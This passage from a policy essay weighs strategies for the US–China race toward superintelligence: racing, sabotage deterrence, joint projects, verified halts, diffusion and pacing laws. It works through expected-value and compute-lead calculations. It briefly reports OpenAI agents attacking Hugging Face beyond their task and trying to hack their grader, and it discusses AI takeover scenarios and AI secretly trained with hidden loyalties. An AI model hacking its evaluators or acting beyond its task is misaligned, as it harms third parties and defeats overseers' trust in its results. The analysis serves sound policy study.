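Aschenbrenner considers two years a healthy lead and thinks two months would leave "no margin at all for safety". The American lead over China is six or seven months, so a six-month pause would use up nearly all of it, and the leading American companies are sometimes only weeks apart. The lead also has to be hard to steal. In 2024 he thought American developers' security was so poor that China could take their key algorithms, or even a finished AGI, and then run its own intelligence explosion with less caution. Security has improved since then, but RAND still thinks no company can protect a model against the most capable states.

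*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the reason for racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to. Winning matters so much only if superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else. But if it does, a rival that is losing has good reason to attack before the leader finishes. A leader in a hurry is also more likely to lose control of a very powerful system. And if the leader keeps control, a few people in its government or its companies gain the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens.

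Aschenbrenner accepts part of this. He expects enormous incentives for first strikes, and would offer China a deal partly to prevent a last-ditch attempt at sabotage. But he thinks a treaty between two nearly level countries would be even less stable. In the 1980s neither superpower could gain much by secretly building more missiles, because the other still had thousands. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country that breaks a treaty could win outright.

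This worry about treaties is reasonable, but his own deal has a timing problem. China has the most reason to accept the deal when it knows it will lose. At that point, it also has the most reason to attack, and Washington has the least need to keep its promises. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also questions his assumption that the United States would care about a safety regime after winning, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment.

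### Threaten to disable a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want states to deter one another from trying to dominate the world with AI. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state that feared a rival's project could respond in increasingly drastic ways:

1. Its spies find out what the rival is building.
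2. Hackers or insiders quietly spoil the training, so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks damage the data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant.
4. Missiles destroy the data centre.
5. The state threatens other things the rival values, or starts a wider conflict.

A government that expects this response won't start a project that its rivals find intolerable. Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already in this position, whether or not they realise it. A government could bury its data centre, but construction might take three to five times as long, and hackers and insiders could still attack it.

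MAIM depends on AI projects being easy to find and damage, so it conflicts with Aschenbrenner's strategy, which needs projects that China can't penetrate. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if developers made their projects very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Carrying out that threat against a nuclear power could start a nuclear war.

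States have sabotaged weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear project and cyberattacks on those of Iran and North Korea. But none of these cases involved two nuclear superpowers, and Iran and North Korea continued their programmes. The cases are therefore weak evidence that the threat of sabotage persuades states to abandon their programmes.

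A threat also works only if the other side knows what would trigger it. The same data centre could train a better office assistant or begin an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states use the threat of attack to demand inspections, so that they don't have to guess what a data centre is doing. They also want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, and to put large data centres far from cities. These measures would make MAIM safer, but with inspections and agreed limits it would closely resemble a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues believe countries will break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. If so, deterrence and treaties may work better together than alone.

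### Build it together

If several countries built AGI in one project, they would have no reason to race one another. Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought suggest modeling such a project on Intelsat, a consortium that the United States and other countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members' votes depended on how much they invested, and the American share began at 61 percent. The United States therefore kept most control, while its partners got a say and a share of the benefits.

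An AGI project like this needs a leader that is far enough ahead that others would rather join than compete, but not so far ahead that it has no use for partners. The United States may be in roughly that position today. No ally has a developer that matches the best American ones, but the Netherlands has ASML, and South Korea makes most of the memory that AI chips need. The project would also have to include most of the leading developers, or those left out could start a race with it.

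A US-led coalition that excludes China risks escalating conflict with it. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a set of policy scenarios from July 2026, includes such a coalition as "Plan B". According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), in this scenario Washington merges the main American developers into a single project under the president's ultimate control. Other countries ask how they can check that the Americans are following the rules, and get no satisfying answer. The United States and China move from cyberattacks to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president has to choose between handing control to AI and escalating towards war.

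Including China from the start might avoid this, but a similar attempt failed in 1946, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan and the Soviet Union refused. Supporters of a joint AGI project could reply that Intelsat began without the Soviet Union and eventually had more than 100 members. But Intelsat had decades to grow, and a joint AGI project may not have that long.

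### Stop, and check that everyone has stopped

MIRI wants countries to halt progress towards superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely. Its researchers published a draft treaty in 2025 that would limit the size of training runs and require monitoring of large groups of AI chips. The physicist Anthony Aguirre also argues that humanity should not develop superhuman general-purpose AI. Unlike the first strategy, a halt could work even if alignment took 30 years.

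Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary moratorium would hold. The hacking ability that makes an AI dangerous also makes armies want it. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would keep developing AI too.

AI 2040 recommends Plan A, a verified slowdown that delays superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) explains how two countries that expect each other to cheat could still make a deal. First, they would take joint control of new chips, which come from a handful of factories. Next, they would use sales records to find existing chips, most of which are in data centres too big to hide. Finally, they would move nearly all chips to licensed sites that both sides could audit. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare.

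The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. A cheat could hide the other 1.5 percent and use it to train a military AI, but the group calculates that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage that way. This matters because it answers Aschenbrenner's fear that a treaty would be easy to break. However, it is the group's own calculation about a hypothetical secret project, so it could be badly wrong.

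Better algorithms could also defeat a limit on chips. In the discussion of the scenario, one reader predicts that researchers will find a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, and proposes criminal penalties for spreading such knowledge. The reply is that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. Plan A instead tries to slow algorithmic progress and let compute grow. If the deal broke down, a government could switch off a data centre but couldn't take back a widely known algorithm.

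To make this credible, the two countries would build new data centres where the other could threaten them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed and the United States and Canada moved to seize the Chinese data centres, China would destroy them first, and the United States would destroy its own in Mongolia. Both would lose the extra compute they had gained under the deal, so neither could use it to race faster than before. It is hard to imagine either government agreeing to this today, but it would make cheating much less attractive.

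Agreements also break down over time. Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. By Alexander's count, the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. Plan A therefore aims to finish within about a decade, whereas a halt with no end date would have to outlast most arms control agreements. The AI Futures Project still considers a halt a serious proposal that might be even better than Plan A.

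### Spread AI widely and prepare for trouble

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly. They reject an assumption behind the other four strategies, that superintelligence might arrive suddenly and give its owner enormous power. They favour letting many companies and countries have AI and making society more resilient, for example by strengthening defences against cyberattacks.

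This strategy suits conditions where open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, and it doesn't need a long lead, a treaty or perfect security. It does need defenders to keep up with attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have a strong advantage in bioterrorism and in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A hospital can't replace all its old software in four months, and a city can't easily protect itself against a new virus.

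They mainly criticize a "hands-off" policy with no testing requirements and no limits on selling chips to adversaries, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't propose. Stopping the spread of AI may also become impossible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. A government that tries to restrict dangerous AI should therefore prepare for those restrictions to fail.

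Resilience works well with any of the other strategies, but a government that relied on it alone would be betting that there won't be an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo, who expects one, also wants AI to spread widely. In Rodriguez and Cox (2026), an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, when it would be much better for the world if they did so last. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor less about the value of spreading AI than about whether AI will spread in time without a deal to slow the leaders down.

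### Who would control the winner?

A project that beats every rival may be dangerous even if its AI does exactly what its owners want. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them, but AI could do that work instead. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that a head of state or a company might command an AI workforce that is loyal only to them. Someone could also secretly train AI systems to serve them, then wait for an army to adopt those systems. And if only a few people had access to the best AI for hacking or military planning, nobody else could resist them effectively.

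Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists this kind of takeover separately from loss of control and catastrophic misuse. It mentions extreme inequality as one possible cause, so a country might lose its democracy without a coup.

Kokotajlo contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. A president could hardly become dictator of the United States by threatening to bomb American cities, but superintelligence would help with every part of a domestic struggle for power. Situational Awareness describes how a dictator with obedient robot police and soldiers would no longer have to fear coups or rebellions. Aschenbrenner offers this as a reason to beat China, but an American president with such robots would be equally safe from coups and rebellions.

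The first strategy carries the greatest risk of this, particularly if it ends with one government project and no serious rivals, and the diffusion strategy carries the least. A joint project is somewhat safer if its members can see how it trains its AI, but board votes would offer little protection against a secret loyalty in that AI. MAIM could prevent one country from ruling the others, though it does little for people inside each country. A halt leaves nobody with superintelligence to abuse, but the inspectors who monitor the world's chips would need some supervision.

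Plan A is intended to limit the danger by making almost all AI research public, so that outsiders could look for hidden loyalties and other companies could catch up. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks this ignores politics. If voters feared AI and distrusted its makers, a president might take over the companies, which could concentrate the power that the plan is meant to spread.

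### What each strategy needs

The table gives the conditions under which each strategy has its best chance.

| Strategy | Lead | Frontier actors | Ability to verify | Security against theft | Difficulty of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win, then spend the lead | About two years | One clear leader | Needed for the final deal | Very strong | Solvable within the lead |
| Deter by sabotage | Short enough for rivals to react in time | A few cautious states | Good enough to recognise a dangerous project | Strong against terrorists, weak against rival states | Can be high, as deterrence may buy time |
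| Joint project | Long enough that others want to join | Few, with most of them inside | Good enough to find outside projects | Very strong | Solvable with shared effort |
| Verified halt | Short, so that the leader also wants a deal | Few states and chip makers | Very strong | Strong for models that already exist | Can be extremely high |
| Diffusion with resilience | Any, but preferably short | Many | Little needed | Little needed | Low enough to fix problems as they appear |

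No strategy fits the conditions of late 2026 perfectly. The first fits poorly because the lead is too short and several American companies are close to the front. Deterrence fits better, since data centres are visible and probably vulnerable, but neither government has said what would make it attack. The small number of chip makers favours a halt, but nobody has yet built the full verification system a halt needs.

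Verification is useful in four of the five rows, so governments could invest in it before they agree on a strategy. Kokotajlo thinks the first equipment would cost billions of dollars, but less than ten billion, and add perhaps 0.1–1 percent to the price of each new data centre. Even $9 billion would be a small fraction of what the largest American cloud companies invest each year.

Alignment is harder to plan for because no one can learn how difficult it is by studying the competition. If it takes six months, a company with today's lead over China might have time to solve it. Kokotajlo expects it to take more than a year, and doubts that a decade would be enough if only humans did the research. If he is right, only a long slowdown or a halt would leave enough time, however well the first strategy was going.

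### Greenblatt's Plans A to D

Greenblatt's plans differ in who makes time for safety work: cooperating governments in Plan A, the American government in Plan B and the leading company in Plan C. Plan D is for a company whose leaders won't give up much speed, so a small group of worried employees does what safety work it can with few resources.

The plans treat the length of the lead and the will to use it as separate conditions. A company that is nine months ahead but won't slow down is in Plan D, and its lead does not improve safety. If two governments agree to slow down together, researchers may get ten years for safety work even though neither country is ever more than a few months ahead.

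Greenblatt and five others wrote AI 2040, which uses the same letters for its plans, with some changes. Its Plan B includes sabotaging China, and it adds a Plan C+, which relies on American regulation. Eli Lifland, another co-author, estimated how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029. The table gives his estimates as Hamamoto reports them, and the range of odds that five of the six co-authors gave for each plan happening. The years in the table are the time between AI that can do all of a developer's coding and AI that could take over the world.

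| Plan in AI 2040 | Years | Avoids AI takeover | Great future | Odds of happening |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: verified slowdown | 6 | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 2–3 | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: regulate at home | 1.5 | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: spend the lead | 1.1 | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 1 | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Plan D is the worst plan and also the one the authors think most likely. A safety researcher should therefore probably prepare for it, while someone with political influence might work on moving to a better plan. On Lifland's estimates, replacing Plan D with Plan C improves the chance of avoiding a takeover by 15 percentage points, and replacing it with Plan A improves it by 47. Shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would therefore help about as much as shifting three points from Plan D to Plan C.

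These numbers are guesses by people who recommend Plan A. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. His colleague Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15 percent, while Lifland's estimate implies a 28 percent chance of takeover, but they may be counting different outcomes.

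### How likely must cheating be before racing is better?

Suppose the American government has to choose between racing China and signing an agreement to slow down. It values each outcome as follows:

- 100 if the United States wins the race safely.
- 70 if both countries keep the agreement and share the benefits.
- 40 if China wins safely.
- 0 if there is a disaster.

The United States would win a race 80 percent of the time, and racing causes a disaster with probability d. If both sides keep the agreement, the risk is only a third as high, roughly the ratio between Lifland's estimates for Plans A and D. If China cheats, assume that it always wins and that its secret project is as dangerous as an open race. The expected values are:

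- Race: (1 − d) × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40) = 88(1 − d)
- Agreement, both keep it: 70(1 − d/3)
- Agreement, China cheats: 40(1 − d)

If the chance of cheating is c, the agreement and the race are equally good when:

(1 − c) × 70(1 − d/3) + c × 40(1 − d) = 88(1 − d)

Solving for c gives the break-even point:

c = [70(1 − d/3) − 88(1 − d)] / [70(1 − d/3) − 40(1 − d)]

With a disaster risk of 50 percent, for example, racing is worth 44, a kept agreement 58.3 and a broken one 20. The government should therefore sign if the chance of cheating is below 14.3 / 38.3, or about 37 percent.

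The next table shows how likely cheating has to be before a country should race, for other disaster risks and other chances of winning.

| Disaster risk of racing | 80% chance of winning | 50% chance | 20% chance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | Race even if nobody cheats | 15% | 66% |
| 30% | 4% | 40% | 76% |
| 50% | 37% | 61% | 84% |
| 75% | 72% | 82% | 93% |

A country with an 80 percent chance of winning should race if the risk of disaster is below about 28 percent, even if it trusts its rival completely. Above that, it should sign an agreement if it trusts its rival enough. If it expects a 25 percent chance that its rival will cheat, the threshold for signing rises to about 42 percent. Lifland puts the risk of takeover under Plan D at 75 percent, and at that level even an agreement that China would probably break is better than racing.

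These thresholds depend on how bad losing would be. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which suggests that losing would be worse than a nuclear war. If a Chinese victory were only as bad as a disaster, and sharing were worth 50, the threshold would be 47 percent instead of 28. A government that saw losing this way might accept an enormous risk. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton thought the first atomic test should go ahead only if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below three in a million.

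The calculation overstates the danger of cheating if inspectors can catch it. Suppose they detect four out of five attempts early enough for the United States to resume the race with an even chance of winning. At a disaster risk of 50 percent, the break-even point rises from 37 to 54 percent. At a risk of 30 percent, it rises only from 4 to about 8 percent, because the agreement is hardly better than racing even if both sides keep it. Good inspections can make an agreement safer, but a government that isn't very afraid of AI would still have little reason to sign one.

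The same table applies to both countries. If the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning, China has a 20 percent chance, so its break-even points are in the last column. At a disaster risk of 10 percent, China should accept an agreement even if it thinks the United States is slightly more likely to cheat than not, while the United States should refuse even an agreement it fully trusts. Astral Codex Ten similarly predicts that China would see an enforced tie as an improvement on losing. The leader is the more reluctant party, and the longer its lead, the more dangerous AI has to look before it will agree to stop. Aschenbrenner would wait to negotiate until American victory was certain, but by then the United States would have less to gain from a deal than at any earlier point in the race.

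## Would slowing down hand the lead to a rival?

The usual argument against slowing American AI development is that China wouldn't slow down too and would overtake the United States. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the American lead is only six to nine months and that "every month counts". After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Sacks argued that the United States shouldn't slow development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV.

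Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a slowdown but accepts part of this argument. Qian quotes his rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, because after that Chinese projects would pull ahead. Today's lead would allow a delay of six or seven months. But this limit holds only if Chinese developers would advance just as fast with fewer new American models to learn from. If an American delay also delayed China, the United States could slow down for longer.

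### What would the proposals slow?

*Pacing* means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable models improve. In June 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro suggested a temporary slowdown to give society time to adapt, according to *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* (Outlook Business). In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research, as Fist and colleagues report.

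*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. First, AI development has sped up since the summer because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task, and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei fears that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet.

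Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about how powerful AI goes wrong from the weak models of the time. They can learn a lot from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. He doesn't want to halt training. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators work inside each company with the access of an employee, developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

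In September, Amodei also suggested a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself as a subject for global talks (Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). By November, he wanted one in American law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, the speed limit, and limits on the pace of frontier AI. The last two would slow developers most directly.

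Under the speed limit, a developer that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own and may extend it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic can still use the model for safety work during the wait. UA.News reports that Amodei compares the mechanism to the control rods in a nuclear reactor.

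The time lost by waiting depends on how much the new model would have sped up research. Suppose researchers work 20 percent faster with it than with the old one. During a 90-day wait, they would do work that would take 75 days with the new model, so they would lose 15 days. They would lose about two days in a 14-day wait. If the new model doubled their speed, they would lose 45 days in a 90-day wait. The speed limit therefore causes little delay while AI contributes little to research, but the delay grows as AI contributes more, which is also when a rival that ignores the limit gains most.

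For the fifth principle, Amodei considers two kinds of law. One would cap the compute developers use to make AI more capable. The other, which he prefers, would bar them from training or deploying models above certain levels of ability without adequate safeguards. A government agency would set those levels.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied within hours. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they propose limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. The limits would rise as safety methods improved. Before passing the first one, a developer would have to show that people could still monitor its models.

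Altman and Brockman would measure ability partly by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Because so much of American developers' compute now goes to reinforcement learning, a limit based mainly on perplexity could miss much of the progress it was meant to slow. They also don't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

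### Cutting compute

ChinaTalk credits the AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of Carnegie and Avi Parrack of Forethought with describing how the United States might pace AI development, and IFP with estimating how much distillation has helped China. But its writer found no work combining the two to ask how an American slowdown would affect Chinese AI. The article considers two policies. The first restricts research inputs, such as compute or automated researchers. The second lets developers keep building models but makes them wait longer before releasing them.

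Restricting compute shortens a lead less than proportionally, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. By IFP's figures, the US has a 16 to 1 advantage in compute, which is four doublings, and each doubling is worth 3.25 months. Halving American compute would therefore remove one of the four doublings and reduce the lead that compute alone would give from 13 months to 9.75.

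Drafting reduces the actual lead over Chinese developers, but we don't know how this benefit to them would change if the lead from compute shrank. It might stay at 6.5 months as long as the compute lead was at least that long, or it might always be half of the compute lead, since today's figures fit both.

| American compute kept | Advantage | Lead from compute alone (months) | Actual lead if drafting recovers 6.5 months | Actual lead if drafting recovers half |
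|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 16 to 1 | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.75 | 3.25 | 4.9 |
| A quarter | 4 to 1 | 6.5 | 0 | 3.25 |
| An eighth | 2 to 1 | 3.25 | 0 | 1.6 |

The United States would keep a lead of three to five months after halving its compute, but a deeper cut might eliminate it. ChinaTalk's writer also concludes that material restrictions would lose the United States a chunk of its lead, but probably not all of it.

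The effect of halving American compute doesn't depend much on the disputed 16-to-1 ratio. If the true ratio is 5 to 1, halving compute still shortens the lead by 3.25 months, leaving about 4.3 of the 7.5 months that compute alone would give.

The calculation does depend on several other assumptions:

- The cut happens once, and American compute then grows as fast as before.
- American researchers keep finding better methods at the same speed, although they have fewer chips for experiments.
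- Every doubling is worth the same number of months.
- China doesn't get more chips as a result.

The second assumption is the least plausible. If the cut also slowed American progress by 10 percent from then on, the lead would shrink by another 1.2 months every year.

A full stop would shrink the American lead much more than a cut would. If American developers stop improving their models and Chinese developers continue at their usual speed, the United States loses a month of its lead every month. The capability thresholds that Amodei prefers could have this effect too. A developer that reached a threshold would have to stay there until its safeguards were good enough, while a Chinese rival further back kept advancing. A compute cap would reduce the lead by less, but it wouldn't guarantee that anyone stopped before building something dangerous.

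### How much time could the United States buy?

Halving compute sets the United States back by only 3.25 months, so it also gives safety researchers only 3.25 more months before American AI reaches any particular level.

A country can gain more time than it loses in lead only if its rival slows down too. Let L be the lead and p the share of an American delay that also delays China. For each month the United States slows down, it loses 1 − p months of lead, so the longest delay before China draws level is:

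L / (1 − p)

With a lead of 6.5 months, the United States can slow down by 6.5 months if p is zero, 13 months if p is 50 percent and 26 months if p is 75 percent. p has to be at least 46 percent for the extra year that Amodei wants, and at least 73 percent for two years.

Nobody has measured p. In the table above, p is zero if drafting always recovers 6.5 months and one half if drafting always recovers half of the lead. A p of one half gives 13 months, the same as the lead that compute alone would provide. On IFP's numbers, the United States might gain an extra year by slowing down on its own, but it would have no lead left at the end. To gain two years, it would probably need a larger lead or an agreement with China.

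Hindustan Times compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. A follower can't take the lead by copying. But unlike a water-skier, Chinese developers have their own chips and researchers, so they would keep advancing if the leader stopped. Kyle Chan argued in written testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain China's progress. If he is right, p may be well below a half.

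### Holding finished models back

ChinaTalk's second policy is better for the American lead because Chinese developers can't distil a model they can't use. If drafting is worth about six months and American companies hold each model back for an extra six, Chinese developers lose about six months of fresh material. The gap between the two countries' public models might hardly change, but the best American models, still unreleased, could end up further ahead.

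On IFP's figures, withholding models could widen the true gap from 6.5 months to as much as 12.5. The gap shouldn't grow much beyond 13 months, because China's own compute would keep it from falling further behind. If the compute ratio is 5 to 1, however, China gains little from following the leader's models, and withholding them would barely widen the gap.

The lead might appear to vanish at first. For six months American companies would release nothing new, while Chinese developers kept releasing models trained with the help of earlier American ones. Epoch AI measures the gap by public releases, so the average gap it reports could fall from seven months to about one. A government that had accepted the delay might panic and cancel it just before it began to work.

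American companies would also lose some sales, but ChinaTalk's writer thinks those sales wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese competitors. A bank that won't send its records to a Chinese company might keep using its old American model for another six months.

The bigger weakness, which the writer acknowledges, is that delaying releases doesn't slow progress. Elon Musk said in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding a model stops criminals from using it and gives hospitals and banks time to prepare, but it does little about Amodei's two concerns. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release, and a company can use a withheld model to build its successor. A government worried about those dangers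 would have to limit what happens inside the companies, and could also delay releases to recover some of the lost lead.

### What could help China catch up?

These calculations would change most obviously if China got more compute. Each doubling of Chinese compute shrinks the American lead as much as halving American compute does, but gives no extra time for safety work. The Chinese government could also pool the country's existing chips. If that gave its best developer four times as many, the developer would gain 6.5 months, which is the entire current American lead. The AI Futures Project once assumed that China would centralise nearly all its compute by 2027 while the United States barely centralised its own, and still expected the United States to have more. But that forecast didn't include a deliberate cut in American compute.

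Recent evidence suggests that Chinese AI companies can't expand their compute freely. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, has allegedly postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. It also reports that data centres elsewhere in Asia have spare capacity after Washington tightened its rental rules. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, which may help it later but requires it to rewrite software now.

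Qian finds that China's other supposed advantages matter little during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power can't make up for a shortage of chips. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, although some well-known researchers have returned to China.

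Theft could end the American lead however fast companies develop AI. If someone stole the best American model for China, China would catch up in a day. A company that delays a model's release by six months has to guard it for that long before earning anything from the public. But developing more slowly also leaves more time for security work. Anthropic used its six-week delay partly for this, and if such work prevents a theft, it could preserve more of the lead than the delay gives up.

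The most serious objection to slowing down is that AI can speed up its own development. The Straits Times reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If the United States gave up all of this help while Chinese developers kept the same benefit, American progress would fall to about half the Chinese speed, and a 6.5-month lead would disappear in about 13 months. CNAS warns that distillation is giving China lasting gains just as AI might start to speed up AI research. MiniMax already claims that one of its models helped with its own training.

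The 60-to-90-day wait would be less severe than this example because it would give up only part of the help. Chinese developers may also gain less from automated researchers than American developers do, because the experiments need chips and Chinese developers have fewer of them. But if a Chinese model became good enough to do most AI research, its developer would depend much less on American releases, and p would fall. A slowdown in 2028 might therefore hand over the lead even if one in 2026 would not have.

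American rivals could catch up much sooner than Chinese ones. If only Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI could build on their advances, using far more chips than Chinese developers have. A company that slowed down voluntarily could therefore lose first place within weeks, even if the United States stayed months ahead of China. A law covering every American developer would solve most of this problem.

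Amodei argues that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills as ways to restrain China. The evidence supports him on modest measures. Waiting a few weeks or halving compute once would probably leave the United States ahead, and longer release delays might even help it. Stopping completely for a year probably wouldn't leave it ahead unless China stopped too.

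The pursuit of a larger lead could replace the slowdown that the lead was supposed to make possible. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI, since nobody she asked could say how big a lead would be enough. A government could avoid this by deciding in advance how much of its lead it was willing to give up. For example, it could let a slowdown shorten the lead by up to three months, then check every quarter how much of the three months was left.

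### Would pacing protect the leaders?

Amodei published his September essay a day after the press reported Anthropic's plans to go public. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) connects the two. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the paper that the leaders want to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for everyone else, and that Anthropic could present slower growth as responsibility. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that established companies can absorb the cost of audits and safety tests, while newcomers would struggle to.

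The Global Times belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, and Chinese developers would benefit if the United States dropped the chip controls that Amodei supports. But Sacks, who wants America to beat China, makes the same accusation of *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes the rules to protect itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but he objects that Anthropic is winning that race and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

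The accusation that Anthropic is protecting its own position fits some of the proposals better than others. Audits and embedded evaluators cost a small company a larger share of its income, so they could protect Anthropic unless the law exempted developers far from the frontier. Capability thresholds, by contrast, stop the leader first and give everyone behind it time to catch up. A company that wanted only to protect its position would be unwise to ask for them, although it might still want a rule that stopped its closest rival from passing it.

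UA.News reports that a draft bill Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked in October, and that an Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. In November Amodei said that states should be free to go further than federal rules in most areas, and that obeying the law shouldn't protect AI companies from being sued for the harm they cause. An incumbent seeking protection would normally want the opposite on both points.

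The economist Alex Tabarrok also doubts the charge. He says that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and many of them distrust the industry. His argument is more reassuring about the main features of a law than about technical details that few voters will read, such as how an agency measures capability.

In June the AI researcher Gary Marcus called Anthropic's proposal "cost-free" rhetoric about an option it didn't plan to take. Anthropic's six-week delay has since weakened that criticism slightly. In any case, a rule can be good for the public even if its supporters profit from it. Legislators can ask whether they would want the same rule if the company in third place had proposed it.

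A cap on training compute could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, but the company's best-known campaign is against the export controls that help make pacing feasible. Jensen Huang has warned that China is "just nanoseconds behind", yet he wants to sell it more chips. 80,000 Hours replies that people who believe the race is close should want to keep the chips from China, and that other customers would buy them if China couldn't. The second point is convincing only while chips are scarce. If a pacing law reduced American developers' demand for chips, Nvidia would have more reason to look for buyers in China, so the government would need to keep its export controls in place.

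### Are rivals allowed to slow down together?

Antitrust law is another obstacle. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. If two carmakers agreed to delay their new models by a year, a court might well treat them as a cartel, even if they said they needed the time for crash tests. An agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI to delay their next models could look much the same. Amodei accepts that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

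Companies can avoid most of this danger by acting separately. Anthropic didn't need anyone's consent to adopt its 14-day wait, and Altman could announce that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. But a company that acts separately can't count on the others to do the same. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. They have started publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures to help create a shared measure, but these come from the company's internal code, and outsiders can't check them.

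Congress could solve both problems by requiring every developer to slow down, or by exempting specific safety agreements from antitrust law. An exemption should be narrow, allowing companies to discuss when a model is safe to train but not what they will charge for it.

President Trump has shown little interest in requiring a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Until the government changes its position, developers can lawfully take only the steps each is willing to take alone, and a company with a rival a few weeks behind is unlikely to take one that could lose it the lead.
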